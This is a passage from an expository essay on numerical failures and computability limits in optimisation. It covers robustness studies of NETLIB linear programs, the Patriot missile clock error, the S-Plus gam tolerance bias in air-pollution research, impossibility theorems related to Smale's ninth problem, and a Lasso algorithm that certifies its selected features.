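Users could hardly run this check routinely, because with $n$ variables and $m$ constraints it requires solving $2n+2m$ further linear programs of about the same size. The smallest problems took under a second, but one with 9,408 variables and 3,136 constraints took almost 67 hours. These calculations also relied on CPLEX's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Ordóñez and Freund concede that a measure near $10^{11}$ is hard to distinguish from an infinite one.

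### Optimal plans that fail when the data shift

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski asked the more practical question of whether a plan computed from a linear program in the same collection would still satisfy the constraints if the true coefficients differed slightly from those in the model. They described the study's design again in a survey, *Robust optimization* (2002).

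Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved 90 NETLIB problems with CPLEX and then tested the solutions against small changes in the uncertain coefficients. A coefficient such as 1 or 0.25 probably expresses the structure of the problem, while one such as 8.598819 probably comes from a measurement or a forecast. They therefore treated a coefficient as exact if it was a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, and they left all equality constraints unchanged. They changed every other coefficient at random by up to 0.01% and checked the original solution against the changed constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, that solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of the right-hand side.

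Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, in *Robust Optimization*, a later book, add that the violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13. The worst case was PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, where it reached 210,000%. They also print one of PILOT4's constraints in full, together with the solution, so anyone can follow the arithmetic. The constraint requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387. At the optimal solution, one variable with the coefficient 1 contributes 104,958.3. Seven others, all with negative and uncertain coefficients, contribute $-104{,}934.9$. The total is

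$$104{,}958.3-104{,}934.9=23.4,$$

which only just meets the requirement. If all seven uncertain coefficients are 0.1% too small in magnitude, the negative part grows by 104.9. The sum then falls short by about 450% of the right-hand side. With independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violated the constraint in half of 1,000 trials, and by more than 150% of the right-hand side in 18% of them.

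CPLEX correctly solved the problem it was given. The fault lies in the problem, which treats rough measurements as exact. Optimisation makes this worse, because the best point usually lies on the boundary set by the constraints, where there is no slack to absorb an error.

The percentages can exaggerate the damage. A shortfall of 105 is 450% of 23.4, but only 0.1% of the quantities that cancel to produce the 23.4. Operators could probably make up the difference from stock if the constraint balances the material flowing through a factory, but the plan fails if the 23.4 units are fuel that a customer must receive. Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that constraints are hard, meaning that no violation is tolerable, but the NETLIB files don't record how often that is true. They also judge which coefficients are "ugly" by how the numbers look, although this seems reasonable.

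Protection against these failures turned out to be cheap. The robust version of a problem requires each constraint to hold for the worst values of the uncertain coefficients. For errors of up to a fraction $\epsilon$, a constraint of the form $\sum_j a_jx_j\ge b$ becomes

$$\sum_j a_jx_j-\epsilon\sum_{j\ \text{uncertain}}|a_j|\,|x_j|\ge b,$$

which can still be written as a linear program with a few extra variables. Protecting the NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every case.

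Making the solution robust to errors worsens the objective more in an antenna design example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's survey. The task is to weight the signals of 40 antenna rings so that the combined response is between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as small as possible elsewhere. With exact weights, the optimal design keeps the unwanted response down to 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the weights, the unwanted response ranged from 97 to 536 in 100 trials, which made the antenna useless. Errors this small can produce a response of 536 only if the magnitudes of the rings' contributions add up to more than 500,000 before the contributions cancel, so the cause is the same as in PILOT4. A robust design had an unwanted response of 0.065, more than three times the original figure, but the errors barely changed it.

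Neither NETLIB study shows that solvers often give wrong answers to the problems users state, and there is some evidence that they don't. The simplex method describes a corner by a list of variables called a basis. *Iterative Refinement for Linear Programming* (Gleixner, Steffy and Wolter, 2015) cites earlier checks in exact arithmetic, which found that the bases from floating-point solvers are often exactly optimal.

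### A missile battery's clock

Records of numerical failures in deployed software are scarce. *Embarrassments due to rounding error* summarizes the replies to a public call for examples. The call drew 64 messages within two days but surprisingly few incidents, and the summary concludes that, except for a few striking cases, rounding problems are "themselves at the level of roundoff".

This may be right, but such a list cannot establish it. People report the errors they notice, and a plausible wrong number often goes unnoticed. A geneticist who follows up the wrong gene because of a numerical error and finds nothing will probably attribute the result to biology. Nobody counts the correct runs either, so we can't calculate a failure rate. A documented incident can still prove that a failure happened, show its consequences and, if the record is good enough, locate the fault.

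In the best-known incident, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby Patriot air-defence battery did not engage the missile. The General Accounting Office investigated at Congress's request. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traces the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

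The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the program multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends. The computer's registers held 24 bits, and Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out that the stored value was $0.1\times(1-2^{-20})$, too small by about $9.54\times10^{-8}$. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the count stood at 3.6 million and the computed time was slow by

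$$3{,}600{,}000\times9.54\times10^{-8}\approx0.343\ \text{seconds}.$$

The radar tracked a missile by searching only a small region, called the range gate, around the missile's predicted next position. The General Accounting Office estimates that an error of 0.343 seconds shifted this region by 687 metres. According to Patriot officials, the system would lose its target after about 20 hours of continuous running, when the shift reached half the width of the gate.

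Skeel noticed that this explanation is incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If both times are too small by the same factor, so is their difference. For two pulses a second apart, the error would be one microsecond.

His further inquiries turned up the missing piece. The Army's programmers had adapted the twenty-year-old software to fast ballistic missiles, and on one occasion they added a more accurate routine for converting time. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The program therefore subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the true times of the two pulses, it computed

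$$t_2-(1-2^{-20})\,t_1=(t_2-t_1)+2^{-20}\,t_1.$$

With $t_1$ at 360,000 seconds, the last term is 0.343 seconds, however short the interval between the pulses.

The problem was easy to solve, and the fault was in the program. The original algorithm would have worked because its rounding errors cancelled, but the half-finished improvement stopped them from cancelling.

The Army also had two weeks' warning, from Israeli data received on 11 February that showed the range gate shifting by 20% after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February and told users on 21 February that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Earlier delivery might not have saved the soldiers, because,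 as Skeel mentions, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Air pollution and a default tolerance

The other well-documented case resembles the lasso tests. In the 1990s, epidemiologists estimated the effect of air pollution on deaths by comparing daily death counts with daily measurements of particles smaller than 10 micrometres. Deaths also vary with the seasons and the weather, so the researchers used a generalised additive model, which allows for these influences through smooth curves. A simplified version is

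$$\log(\text{expected deaths})=\alpha+\beta\cdot\text{particles}+s_1(\text{temperature})+s_2(\text{date})+\text{day of the week},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are curves fitted to the data and $\beta$ is the effect of interest.

Many of them fitted this model with the gam function of S-Plus, a commercial statistics package. Like MATLAB's lasso routine, gam adjusts the terms one at a time, in repeated rounds. By default, it stopped when the changes fell below $10^{-3}$, or after ten rounds. The effect of pollution was itself only a few deaths in a thousand, so this tolerance could let gam stop while $\beta$ was still far from converged.

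*On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies* (Dominici, McDermott and colleagues, 2002) tested this on 1,000 artificial series of daily deaths for Pittsburgh, in which deaths rose by 0.51% for every 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. With its default settings, gam overestimated the effect by 36% on average. With a tolerance of $10^{-15}$ and up to 1,000 rounds, the bias fell to 7%. A simpler model that represents the curves by a fixed set of functions had a bias of 2%. The default settings caused more bias when the true effect was smaller and when particle levels followed the seasons and the weather more closely.

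They then reanalysed the largest American study, which covered 90 cities. The published estimate was a 0.41% increase in deaths per 10 micrograms. The stricter tolerance reduced it to 0.27%, and the simpler model gave 0.21%. If the last figure is the most accurate, the stopping rule caused about 0.14 of the 0.20 percentage points of error.

Most of the error came from the program's default settings, since the same algorithm did much better when a stricter tolerance made it run for longer. But in a variant of the simulation with less flexible seasonal curves, the stricter tolerance reduced the bias only from 22% to 17%, while the simpler model had no bias. The gam function also understated the uncertainty of its estimates at any tolerance. These remaining errors come from the statistical method and its formula for uncertainty, so more computing would not remove them.

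The default affected much of the literature on air pollution and health. The Health Effects Institute's *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003) reports that most time-series studies in the field used this type of model. *How to determine life expectancy change of air pollution mortality* estimates that the typical overestimate before 2003 was perhaps a third. The US Environmental Protection Agency was finishing a review of the evidence on particles when the error was discovered, and Dominici, McDermott and Hastie report in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* that the discovery delayed the review.

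The main finding still held, because even the lowest of the three estimates is more than three standard errors above zero. However, the original output showed no sign of a problem. The published estimate of 0.41% had a standard error of 0.05, so the usual margin of two standard errors ran from 0.31% to 0.51% and excluded both corrected figures.

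## What no algorithm can compute or certify

Many of the failures described so far were avoidable. A stricter tolerance removed most of the error in the air-pollution estimates, and linprog would have found the right corner by comparing two objective values. But for some problems, no program can be right on every input. The linear program that linprog failed on is enough to prove this.

### A proof with two corners

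The task is again

$$\min_x\ x_1+x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+(1-d)x_2=1,\quad x_1,x_2\ge0,$$

but $d$ can now be any number between $-0.01$ and $0.01$. On the segment of feasible points, the objective equals $1+d\,x_2$. If $d$ is positive, the minimiser is $(1,0)$. If $d$ is negative, it is the other end, $(0,\,1/(1-d))$, which is close to $(0,1)$. If $d$ is zero, the objective is 1 on the whole segment, so every point of the segment is a minimiser and a program may return any of them.

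In the inexact-input model, the program can read $d$ only through approximations, which it can request to any finite accuracy. Suppose that the program always halts, and consider its run on $d=0$ when every approximation it receives is exactly 0. It halts after finitely many requests and returns some point $p$. Let $2^{-k}$ be the finest accuracy it requested.

Now let $d$ be positive or negative, with $|d| < 2^{-k}$. Zero is still a valid approximation to $d$ at every accuracy the program asked for, so the program may receive the same zeros as before, in which case it goes through the same steps and returns the same $p$. But the correct answer is $(1,0)$ for positive $d$ and roughly $(0,1)$ for negative $d$. These points lie about 1.4 apart, so the program's error is at least about 0.7 for one of the two signs.

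The proof assumes only that the program answers after reading a finite amount of input. It therefore holds whatever the program's method, speed or memory, and even if its arithmetic is exact. The input on which a program fails depends on the program. A different program could read more digits and get that input right, but it would fail for some smaller $d$.

The difficulty disappears if the user wants only the minimum value. That value is the smaller of 1 and $1/(1-d)$, which changes only slightly when $d$ changes slightly, so a program can compute it to any accuracy. The difficulty also disappears if the program need not always halt. The program can then read more digits of $d$ until they determine its sign, so it gives the right answer for every non-zero $d$ and runs forever when $d$ is zero.

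### Flipping coins

A program that makes random choices might seem able to escape the argument. Suppose that such a program always halts. On $d=0$, choose $k$ so large that the chance of its asking for more accuracy than $2^{-k}$ is at most some tiny number $\eta$. If $d$ is smaller than $2^{-k}$ in magnitude, all the other runs go exactly as they would at zero. No answer is close to both corners, so a run that is right for $d$ is wrong for $-d$. The two success probabilities therefore satisfy

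$$P(\text{right for }d)+P(\text{right for }-d)\le1+2\eta,$$

and at least one of them is at most $\tfrac12+\eta$. Since $\eta$ can be as small as we like, no program can guarantee a success rate above 1/2. A program that ignores $d$ and picks a corner by flipping a coin already achieves 1/2.

A program can succeed more often if it may sometimes run forever, even when running forever counts as a failure. Suppose it rolls a die. On a 1 or 2 it returns $(1,0)$, on a 3 or 4 it returns the other corner, and on a 5 or 6 it reads digits of $d$ until it can determine the sign, then returns the correct corner. If $d$ is non-zero, one of the two guesses is correct and reading digits also works, so the program succeeds with probability 2/3. If $d=0$, both guesses are correct and only reading digits fails, because it never ends, so the probability is again 2/3.

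No program can improve on this. Suppose one succeeds with probability at least $p$ on every input, and let $h$ be the probability that it halts on $d=0$, so that $h\ge p$. For a tiny $d$ of either sign, the runs that halted at zero give the same answers as before, apart from a negligible fraction, and each answer is right for at most one sign. The remaining runs, a share of $1-h$, may be right for both signs. Adding the success probabilities for the two signs gives

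$$2p\le h+2(1-h)=2-h\le2-p,$$

so $p\le2/3$.

The figure of 2/3 depends on how the user treats ties. If only $(1,0)$ counted as correct at $d=0$, the program would have to halt there with that answer at least a fraction $p$ of the time. It would then give the same answer almost as often for a tiny negative $d$, where it is wrong, and the limit would fall back to 1/2.

### Smale's ninth problem

These arguments are small versions of a theorem about linear programming, the ninth problem on the mathematician Steve Smale's list for the 21st century. Smale asked for an algorithm that works with real numbers, decides whether a system of inequalities $Ax\ge y$ has a solution and, if so, finds one. The algorithm should run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

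Leonid Khachiyan had proved that this is possible for rational data, a result that reached the front page of The New York Times. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a later refinement bounds the running time by a multiple of

$$n^{3.5}L^2\cdot\log L\cdot\log\log L,$$

where $n$ is the number of variables and $L$ is the number of digits needed to write down the data. A cosine in the matrix usually has infinitely many digits, so $L$ is infinite and the bound is useless. In the same list, Smale called for models of computation that "process approximate inputs and which permit round-off computations".

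Bastounis and colleagues combine the two requests into what they call the extended Smale's 9th problem. They ask whether an algorithm given only approximations to the data can decide if a problem is feasible and, if it is, find a minimiser to $K$ correct digits, meaning an error of at most $10^{-K}$. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in $K$ and the number of variables. The question covers linear programs, basis pursuit and two forms of the Lasso.

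The answer depends on the last two digits. For each of these problems and each $K$ above 2, Bastounis and colleagues construct a single class of inputs. For $K=10$, this class has the following properties.

| Correct digits wanted | What is possible on this class |
|---|---|
| 10 | No program that always halts succeeds on every input |
| 9 | A program exists, but no limit on its running time holds for every input |
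| 8 | A program succeeds on every input in polynomial time |

For ten digits, the limits for randomised programs are again 1/2 if they always halt and 2/3 if they may run forever. The first two rows hold even for problems as small as four equations with five unknowns. The first row also holds if a computer program can generate every approximation, so the result does not depend on uncomputable numbers.

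A simplified class, made from the two-corner program, shows how a single digit can matter so much. Replace the right-hand side 1 by a small number $r$. The two corners are then about $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$, and the midpoint between them is about $0.7r$ from each. Put two kinds of problem into the class:

- problems with $r=3\times10^{-10}$, in which $d$ may be zero;
- problems with $r=3\times10^{-9}$, in which $d$ is never zero.

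A program can tell from $r$ which kind of problem it has. For ten digits, no program can solve the problems with the smaller $r$, because the earlier proof gives an error of about $2.1\times10^{-10}$ on some input, which exceeds the allowed $10^{-10}$. For nine digits, the midpoint is accurate enough when $r$ is the smaller number. When $r$ is the larger number, the midpoint is off by $2.1\times10^{-9}$, so the program has to find the sign of $d$. It always can, since $d$ is not zero, but it needs more digits as $d$ gets closer to zero. For eight digits, it can always return the midpoint without using $d$.

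The actual construction is much longer because it must work for the Lasso and basis pursuit, and for any number of variables. Bastounis and colleagues also prove a similar theorem about deciding whether a feasible point with a given objective value exists. This question arose thousands of times in the computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing.

### Good condition numbers do not help

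These inputs are well conditioned, at least by three standard measures, unlike the nearly parallel equations on which a linear solver fails. For every input in the class, the condition number of $AA^*$, the product of the matrix $A$ and its transpose, is at most 3.2. The measure of closeness to infeasibility, where the problem has one, is at most 4, and the condition number of the map from data to minimiser is at most 179. No entry of $A$ exceeds 1 in magnitude, and no entry of $y$ exceeds 2.

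This seems to contradict the rule that the forward error is at most roughly the condition number times the backward error. With a condition number of 179, data accurate to 20 digits should give an answer accurate to about 17. The explanation lies in how Bastounis and colleagues define the condition number of the solution map. Write $\Xi(x)$ for the set of minimisers that belong to the data $x$. Then

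$$\mathrm{Cond}(\Xi)=\sup_{x}\ \lim_{\epsilon\to0}\ \sup_{0<\|z\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\mathrm{dist}\big(\Xi(x+z),\,\Xi(x)\big)}{\|z\|},$$

where the distance between two sets of minimisers is the distance between their closest points. The changes $z$ affect only those entries that vary within the class.

In the two-corner program, the condition number is small for every $d$ (about 1), even though the minimiser jumps by 1.4 when $d$ passes through zero. If $d$ is one millionth, changes smaller than a millionth leave the minimiser at $(1,0)$. If $d$ is negative, the minimiser $(0,\,1/(1-d))$ moves about as fast as $d$ does. At $d=0$, every point on the segment between the two corners is a minimiser. After a tiny change in $d$, the new minimiser is on that segment or very close to it, so the closest-point distance is tiny.

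The rule for forward errors still holds, but only for changes too small to reach the tie, and the condition number does not indicate how small they must be. Linear equations have no such limit, because the bound $\kappa(A)\,\|r\|/\|b\|$ holds for a residual of any size. A user who interprets the condition number in optimisation as they would for linear equations will trust a small value too much.

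A different condition number becomes infinite at a tie. Scaled by the size of the data, it is about $1.4/|d|$ in the two-corner program, so its large value is a clear warning sign when $d$ is near zero. A large value can also be a false alarm. Bastounis and colleagues give basis pursuit problems from imaging that a program can solve quickly even though this condition number is infinite.

### Generalised hardness of approximation

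For many planning problems, such as scheduling, finding the exact optimum seems to take impractically long, but an algorithm may still find a solution within, say, 20% of the optimal cost in polynomial time. Computer scientists have long known that some of these problems have a sharp accuracy threshold, which polynomial-time algorithms can come arbitrarily close to but not exceed. This phenomenon, called hardness of approximation, rests on the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, roughly that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Many of the thresholds would vanish if the conjecture were false.

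The last two digits in the extended Smale problem are also thresholds, but of a different kind. Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023), in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*, compare ordinary hardness of approximation, which limits what an algorithm can do in polynomial time, with generalised hardness of approximation, which can limit what an algorithm can do at all. The latter generally holds whether or not P equals NP. For basis pursuit without noise, they state that for every whole number $K$ there is a class of inputs on which an algorithm can find a minimiser to any accuracy coarser than $10^{-K}$, but no algorithm can do so to any finer accuracy.

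The ordinary theory also usually concerns the objective value of a solution, whereas the theorems about linear programs and basis pursuit concern the minimiser's position. The objective value in the two-corner linear program has no threshold, since an algorithm can compute it to any accuracy.

Wind and colleagues use the threshold to settle a question about training neural networks. They study a very simple network, called a diagonal linear network, which represents a vector as $\theta_+^p-\theta_-^p$, with the powers taken entry by entry. Training starts with every weight equal to a small number $\alpha$ and continues until the network fits the equations $Ax=y$. Earlier work had shown that the trained vector has nearly the smallest possible sum of absolute entries. Wind and colleagues prove that it also lies close to an actual minimiser of basis pursuit, with an error of at most

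$$C_1\|y\|_2\left(\frac{\alpha^p}{\|y\|_2}\right)^{C_2}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the matrix $A$. If one pair worked for every matrix, a program could calculate how small $\alpha$ must be for any desired accuracy, simulate the training, and find a minimiser for every input. Generalised hardness of approximation rules this out, so no single pair works for every matrix. For the same reason, no algorithm can find a suitable $\alpha$ for every input, even though one always exists.

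### Counting limits

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. The Solvability Complexity Index, which Bastounis and colleagues use in their proofs, grades them by how many nested limits a program must take to reach the answer. The index generalises the arithmetical hierarchy, a classification of decision problems from logic, to problems with numerical answers.

| Limits needed | Example | How to reach the answer |
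|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is a given whole number prime? | Try all smaller divisors |
| 1 | Does a given program ever halt? | Run it for $t$ steps and answer yes if it has halted; let $t$ grow |
| 2 | Does it halt on every input? | Test inputs 1 to $n$ for $t$ steps each; let $t$ grow, then $n$ |
| 3 | Does it halt on all but finitely many inputs? | Test inputs $m$ to $n$ for $t$ steps each; let $t$ grow, then $n$, then $m$ |

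With one limit, an algorithm's successive answers are eventually right, but nobody can tell when. For example, an algorithm can test whether a program halts by running it and answering "no" until it does. If the program has not halted after a million steps, the answer is still "no", but the next step may change it. This guarantee is weaker than the one in ordinary numerical computation, such as finding the digits of $\sqrt2$, where each approximation has a known error bound.

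Solving the two-corner program requires one limit. At stage $n$, the algorithm obtains an approximation to $d$ accurate to within $2^{-n}$. It returns the second corner if the approximation is below $-2^{-n}$, and $(1,0)$ otherwise. If $d$ is negative, the approximations eventually fall below this bound, and the algorithm returns the second corner from then on. If $d$ is zero or positive, it always returns $(1,0)$, which is correct. The answers therefore converge to a solution for every $d$, but no fixed stage is guaranteed to give a correct answer for every $d$.

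For some problems no finite number of limits is enough. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of resolving the ambiguities in a mathematical text, which a program must do to translate the text into a formal language. Whether a definition makes sense can depend on the answer to a computational problem of any level. This result concerns all possible texts, so it does not imply that any particular article is hard to translate.

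Researchers have applied the index most often to spectra, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a matrix's eigenvalues. The possible energies of a quantum system are one example. The usual method cuts a finite block out of an infinite matrix and computes the block's eigenvalues, some of which may be unrelated to the spectrum of the infinite matrix. *Sharp Computational Bounds for Spectral Types of Schrödinger Operators* (2026) extends the classification from computing the spectrum to dividing it into types, which is even harder.

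Sorg (2026), in *Foundational Analysis of the Solvability Complexity Index*, asks what such a count means. In the index's most general form, an algorithm may do anything with the finitely many values it has read. *Computation and Verification of Spectra for Non-Hermitian Systems* (2025) uses this generality to make its impossibility results as strong as possible, since they then cannot stem from too narrow a choice of permitted operations. But the same generality makes a low index almost meaningless. For example, the input to the halting problem is a finite text, so an unrestricted "algorithm" can read all of it and return the right answer, which lowers the index from 1 to 0. Sorg describes decision problems whose unrestricted index is 0 even though no finite number of limits would let a computer solve them.

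Sorg concludes that a statement such as "this problem needs two limits" has a definite meaning only if it specifies the information and operations the program may use. The two-corner program needs one limit if it receives approximations, and none if it can test exactly whether $d$ is negative. Sorg also requires a single program to produce all the approximations, because otherwise someone could choose a different program for each stage. Under suitable conditions of this kind, the number of limits agrees with a measure from computable analysis, the theory of computing with real numbers through approximations.

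This criticism does not weaken the theorem on the extended Smale problem. The theorem's impossibility results hold even for unrestricted algorithms, and for its positive results Bastounis and colleagues construct programs for standard models of a computer.

### No perfect exit flag

A solver that cannot always be right could still report when it is wrong, but linprog's exit flag did not do this. A separate checking program cannot always make up for this. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for some classes of inputs, no program can reliably decide whether a solver's answer has $K$ correct digits, even if it is also given a nearly exact solution.

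The theorem covers linear programs, basis pursuit and the Lasso, again with inputs that are well conditioned by the same three measures. It assumes that the solver always halts and that its answers are close to a correct solution of some problem in the class. The second condition excludes solvers whose failures a checker could easily recognise because the answers are not of the right type.

A nearly exact solution does not help the checker, because it can differ from the solver's answer even when the solver is right. In the two-corner program, suppose that the solver correctly returns $(1,0)$ at $d=0$. If $d$ is negative and close enough to zero, the solver receives the same zeros and returns $(1,0)$ again, which is now wrong. In both cases the checker may receive a solution very close to $(0,1)$, because $(0,1)$ is also a correct answer at $d=0$. The checker then cannot determine whether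 the solver has found a different minimiser or has failed. At $d=0$ it must approve the answer after finitely many requests for digits, so it also approves the wrong answer when $d$ is negative and close enough to zero.

The argument depends on the tie between minimisers, because if each problem had only one, a checker with a nearly exact solution could detect every large error. Bastounis and colleagues also find classes of linear programs and basis pursuit problems on which no checker can succeed alone, but one can if given a nearly exact solution.

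Random choices do not help. A checker that approves the answer at $d=0$ with probability $p$ approves the wrong answer nearly as often when $d$ is tiny and negative, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both cases. Letting the checker run forever doesn't raise the limit to 2/3 this time, because at $d=0$ only one verdict is correct and the checker must halt to give it.

Checking can therefore be harder than solving, in the sense that a perfect exit flag for the solver in the example would let us solve every problem in the class, but even a supply of nearly exact solutions would not give us the flag. If the flag indicates success, we can return the solver's answer. If it indicates failure, $d$ cannot be zero, because every point of the segment is correct when $d = 0$, so a program that reads the digits of $d$ until it finds the sign will halt.

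The theorem applies to flags that must return yes or no on every input. A flag with a third value, such as "unknown" in HiGHS, can be correct whenever it returns yes or no.

### What this means for a typical user

A sceptic can object that all this follows from the old fact that a program working with approximations can compute only continuous functions, which never jump. The minimiser of the two-corner program jumps at $d=0$, so no program can compute it. The sceptic can add that the problem occurs only at a single point. If $d$ is a random number between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, a program that reads one more binary digit at a time needs fewer than ten reads on average to find its sign. The chance that 50 reads are not enough is less than one in a trillion.

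Much of this objection is right. The jump is the core of the proof, and the theorems describe the worst input in a class without showing how often such inputs occur in practice. Every problem a given user solves could still be easy. But the theorems add to the old fact by establishing how many digits are lost, how much can be recovered with randomness, and that neither good condition numbers nor nearly exact solutions remove the difficulty.

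Bastounis and colleagues reply that non-computability "is not rare", citing their tests on random data. These tests do not support this claim well. Even with 10,000 uniform features, 64-bit arithmetic easily resolves the typical gap between the two largest entries. A program that picked the largest entry would nearly always be right until the number of features approached $10^{15}$. The failures of spgl1 and lasso on these problems are therefore evidence about how the solvers work and stop, not evidence that the problems are uncomputable.

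Exact ties are more common in practice than they would be in random data. Two suppliers may charge the same price, or a table may contain the same measurement twice. An ordinary solver still gives a correct answer when there is a tie, because any of the minimisers is correct. A program that must determine the sign of $d$ before it answers would never finish on a tie, so designers who want a program that is never wrong have to plan for ties.

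Whether the theorems apply depends on what the stored numbers represent. If they are the exact data, they are rational, and an algorithm that uses exact arithmetic can find a minimiser in polynomial time. The tests of linprog used exact data, so the theorems do not explain why it returned the wrong corner. If the numbers approximate values given by formulas, such as cosines, the program can obtain more digits and the theorems apply directly. If they are measurements, the user is worse off than the theorems assume, because nobody can supply more digits on request.

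No solver can accept every linear program or Lasso problem with real-valued data, always halt, and always return a point close to a minimiser, so users have to give up one of these properties. A planner can usually accept a point that is not close to a minimiser, but a geneticist choosing between two genes cannot, because there is no intermediate answer. The geneticist would be better served by a program that sometimes returns no answer.

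## When a program can guarantee its answer or must decline to give one

In the first part of *When Can You Trust Feature Selection?*, Bastounis and colleagues design a program of this kind for the Lasso. It reads the data with increasing precision and returns a support set only once no other set is possible. For some inputs, it can never rule out every other set, so it runs forever.

### The distance to a different answer

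The program depends on a condition number designed for support sets. For a Lasso problem with data $y$ and $A$, let $d(y,A)$ be the size of the smallest change in the data after which a minimiser can have a different support set. The size of a change is the largest amount by which it alters any single entry. The Lasso condition number is

$$\mathcal C(y,A)=\frac{1}{d(y,A)}.$$

This condition number is infinite if arbitrarily small changes are enough, and the input is then called ill-posed. Unlike most condition numbers, it does not include a factor for the size of the data, because the penalty $\lambda$ stays fixed when the data grow, so rescaling the data gives a different problem.

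In the two-feature problem with $A=(1-\epsilon,\ 1)$, $y=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the correct support set is {2}. Raising the first entry by $\epsilon/2$ and lowering the second by the same amount produces a tie, and no smaller change affects the support set. The condition number is therefore $2/\epsilon$. It equals 20,000 when $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, the gap at which MATLAB's lasso routine first chose the wrong features.

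An input can be ill-posed even without a tie. Suppose there is one feature, with $A=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. For positive $y$, the minimiser is $y-0.05$ if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. At $y=0.05$ the minimiser is unique, and a program can compute it to any accuracy. But the support set is empty at $y=0.05$ and {1} for any larger $y$, so no finite number of digits of $y$ is enough to determine whether the feature belongs in the set.

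### Reading until the answer is certain

Computing $d(y,A)$ directly would mean searching through all nearby problems. Bastounis and colleagues instead estimate it from three quantities that a program can calculate from a minimiser $x$ with support set $S$. Write $a_j$ for the column of $A$ that belongs to feature $j$, and $r=y-Ax$ for the part of $y$ that the minimiser leaves unexplained. At a minimiser, $|a_j\cdot r|$ equals $\lambda/2$ for every selected feature and is at most $\lambda/2$ for the others. The three quantities are:

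- $\sigma_1=\lambda/2-\max_{j\notin S}|a_j\cdot r|$, which is small if a rejected feature has almost qualified;
- $\sigma_2$, the smallest eigenvalue of $A_S^{\top}A_S$, where $A_S$ contains only the selected columns, which is small if some selected features nearly duplicate others;
- $\sigma_3=\min_{i\in S}|x_i|$, which is small if a selected feature has almost dropped out.

Let $\sigma$ be the smallest of $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2^2$ and $\sigma_3$. It is zero exactly when the input is ill-posed, and a program can use it to compute a lower bound on $d(y,A)$. In the two-feature example, $r=0.05$, so $\sigma_1=0.05\,\epsilon$, while $\sigma_2=1$ and $\sigma_3=0.95$. Therefore $\sigma=\sigma_1=0.05\,\epsilon$, and only the rejected feature could make the input nearly ill-posed.

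The program works in rounds. In round $n$ it takes the following steps.

1. It requests all the data to within $\delta=16^{-n}$, or $4n$ binary digits.
2. It treats these approximations as exact data and computes a minimiser in exact arithmetic. This is possible because the Lasso can be written as a quadratic program, for which exact algorithms exist.
3. It computes $\sigma$ for the approximate data and tests whether
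$$\sigma>\Big(6\cdot2^{-n}\,N\,(\lambda+\lambda^{-1})\,H^2\Big)^2,$$
where $N$ is the number of features and $H$ is the largest of three numbers: 1, the sum of the absolute entries of $A$, and the same sum for $y$.
4. If the test succeeds, along with a minor check on the size of the data, it returns the support set and the number $16^n$. Otherwise it starts round $n+1$.

If the test succeeds, no change smaller than $2\delta$ can alter the support set of the approximate problem. The true data differ from the approximate data by at most $\delta$, so the support set found from the approximate data is correct for the true data. The true data are also at least $\delta$ away from any change of support set, so the same calculation shows that their condition number, which measures the answer's sensitivity, is at most $16^n$.

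If the condition number is finite, the program always halts. The number of arithmetic operations is at most a constant times

$$N^3\Big[\log_2\!\big(N^2M^2\,\mathcal C\big)\Big]^2,$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute entry in the data, or 1 if that is larger. The condition number enters only through its logarithm, so making a problem a thousand times more sensitive adds just 10 to the expression in brackets. If the condition number is infinite, the program never halts, and a waiting user cannot distinguish this case from a slow one.

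The guarantee requires very precise input data. For the two-feature problem with a gap of $10^{-4}$, the test first succeeds in round 18, after the program has requested 72 binary digits. Data accurate to 16 binary digits would determine the support set, so the test is very cautious. Larger problems need more digits. With 100 measurements of 1,000 features, entries of ordinary size, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the test needs about 200 binary digits, whereas a 64-bit floating-point number stores 52. No laboratory can measure a gene's activity that precisely, although a program can calculate a cosine to 200 digits.

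A better test could use fewer digits, but no test can ensure a correct answer for every input. An open set contains, along with each of its points, everything sufficiently close to that point. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if an open set of inputs contains even one ill-posed input, every algorithm returns a wrong support set or runs forever on some input in that open set. In the one-feature problem, if a program halts at $y=0.05$ and returns the empty set, it can return the same for a slightly larger $y$, where the correct set is {1}. If it returns {1}, it is wrong at 0.05. This theorem covers any class of inputs that allows small changes in all the data, whereas the theorem on Smale's problem needed specially constructed classes.

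### Fixed precision and random data

Ordinary software reads each number only once, to within an error of some fixed $2^{-k}$. In the second part of the feature-selection paper, Bastounis and colleagues prove that such a program must fail on some inputs if the condition number exceeds $2^{k+1}$.

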